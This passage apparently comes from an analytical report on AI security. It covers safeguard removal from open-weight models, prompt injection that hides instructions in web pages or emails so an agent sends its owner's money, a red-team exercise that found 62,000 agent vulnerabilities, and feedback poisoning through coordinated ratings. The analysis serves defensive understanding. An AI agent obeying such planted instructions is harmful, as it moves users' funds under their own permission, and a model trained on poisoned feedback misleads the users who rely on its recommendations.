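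Publishing a model's weights also limits what safeguards can do, because anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove them, and the developer cannot repair the copies. Open models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, according to the UK institute's report. If that gap holds, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model delays access to a dangerous ability by well under a year, unless developers of open models find a way to leave that ability out.

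There is less evidence on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The attacker may get no immediate reply, but can test the attack on their own copy of the product first. The financial motive is likely to grow, since people increasingly trust agents to move money. An agent that follows a hidden instruction acts with its owner's permission, so a bank would see a payment from the right customer, much as it does when a thief persuades the customer to send the money.

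The UK AI Security Institute reports that an exercise with Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. This is direct evidence that attackers have many openings, though the total does not separate prompt injection from other attacks. It also does not show how long a defence holds after a provider installs it. There is no direct evidence on that point, only an analogy from the fraud record.

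### Attacks through the feedback itself

A system that retrains on data from its users gives attackers another way to manipulate it, because they can supply some of that data. Sparse signals are the easiest to distort. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 replies, a million replies receive about 1,000 hearts. An attacker with 100 accounts could double that total by giving ten hearts from each account, all to replies that recommend one product.

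The institute says its work with Anthropic on poisoned training data showed that even tiny corruptions can spread through training. That makes an attack through ratings plausible, but it is not a documented case of one. Han and colleagues describe some user feedback as adversarial and say they left such examples in the training data, relying on the separate safety reward to offset them. That reward penalises dangerous answers, so it would probably do little against a campaign to promote a harmless but inferior product.
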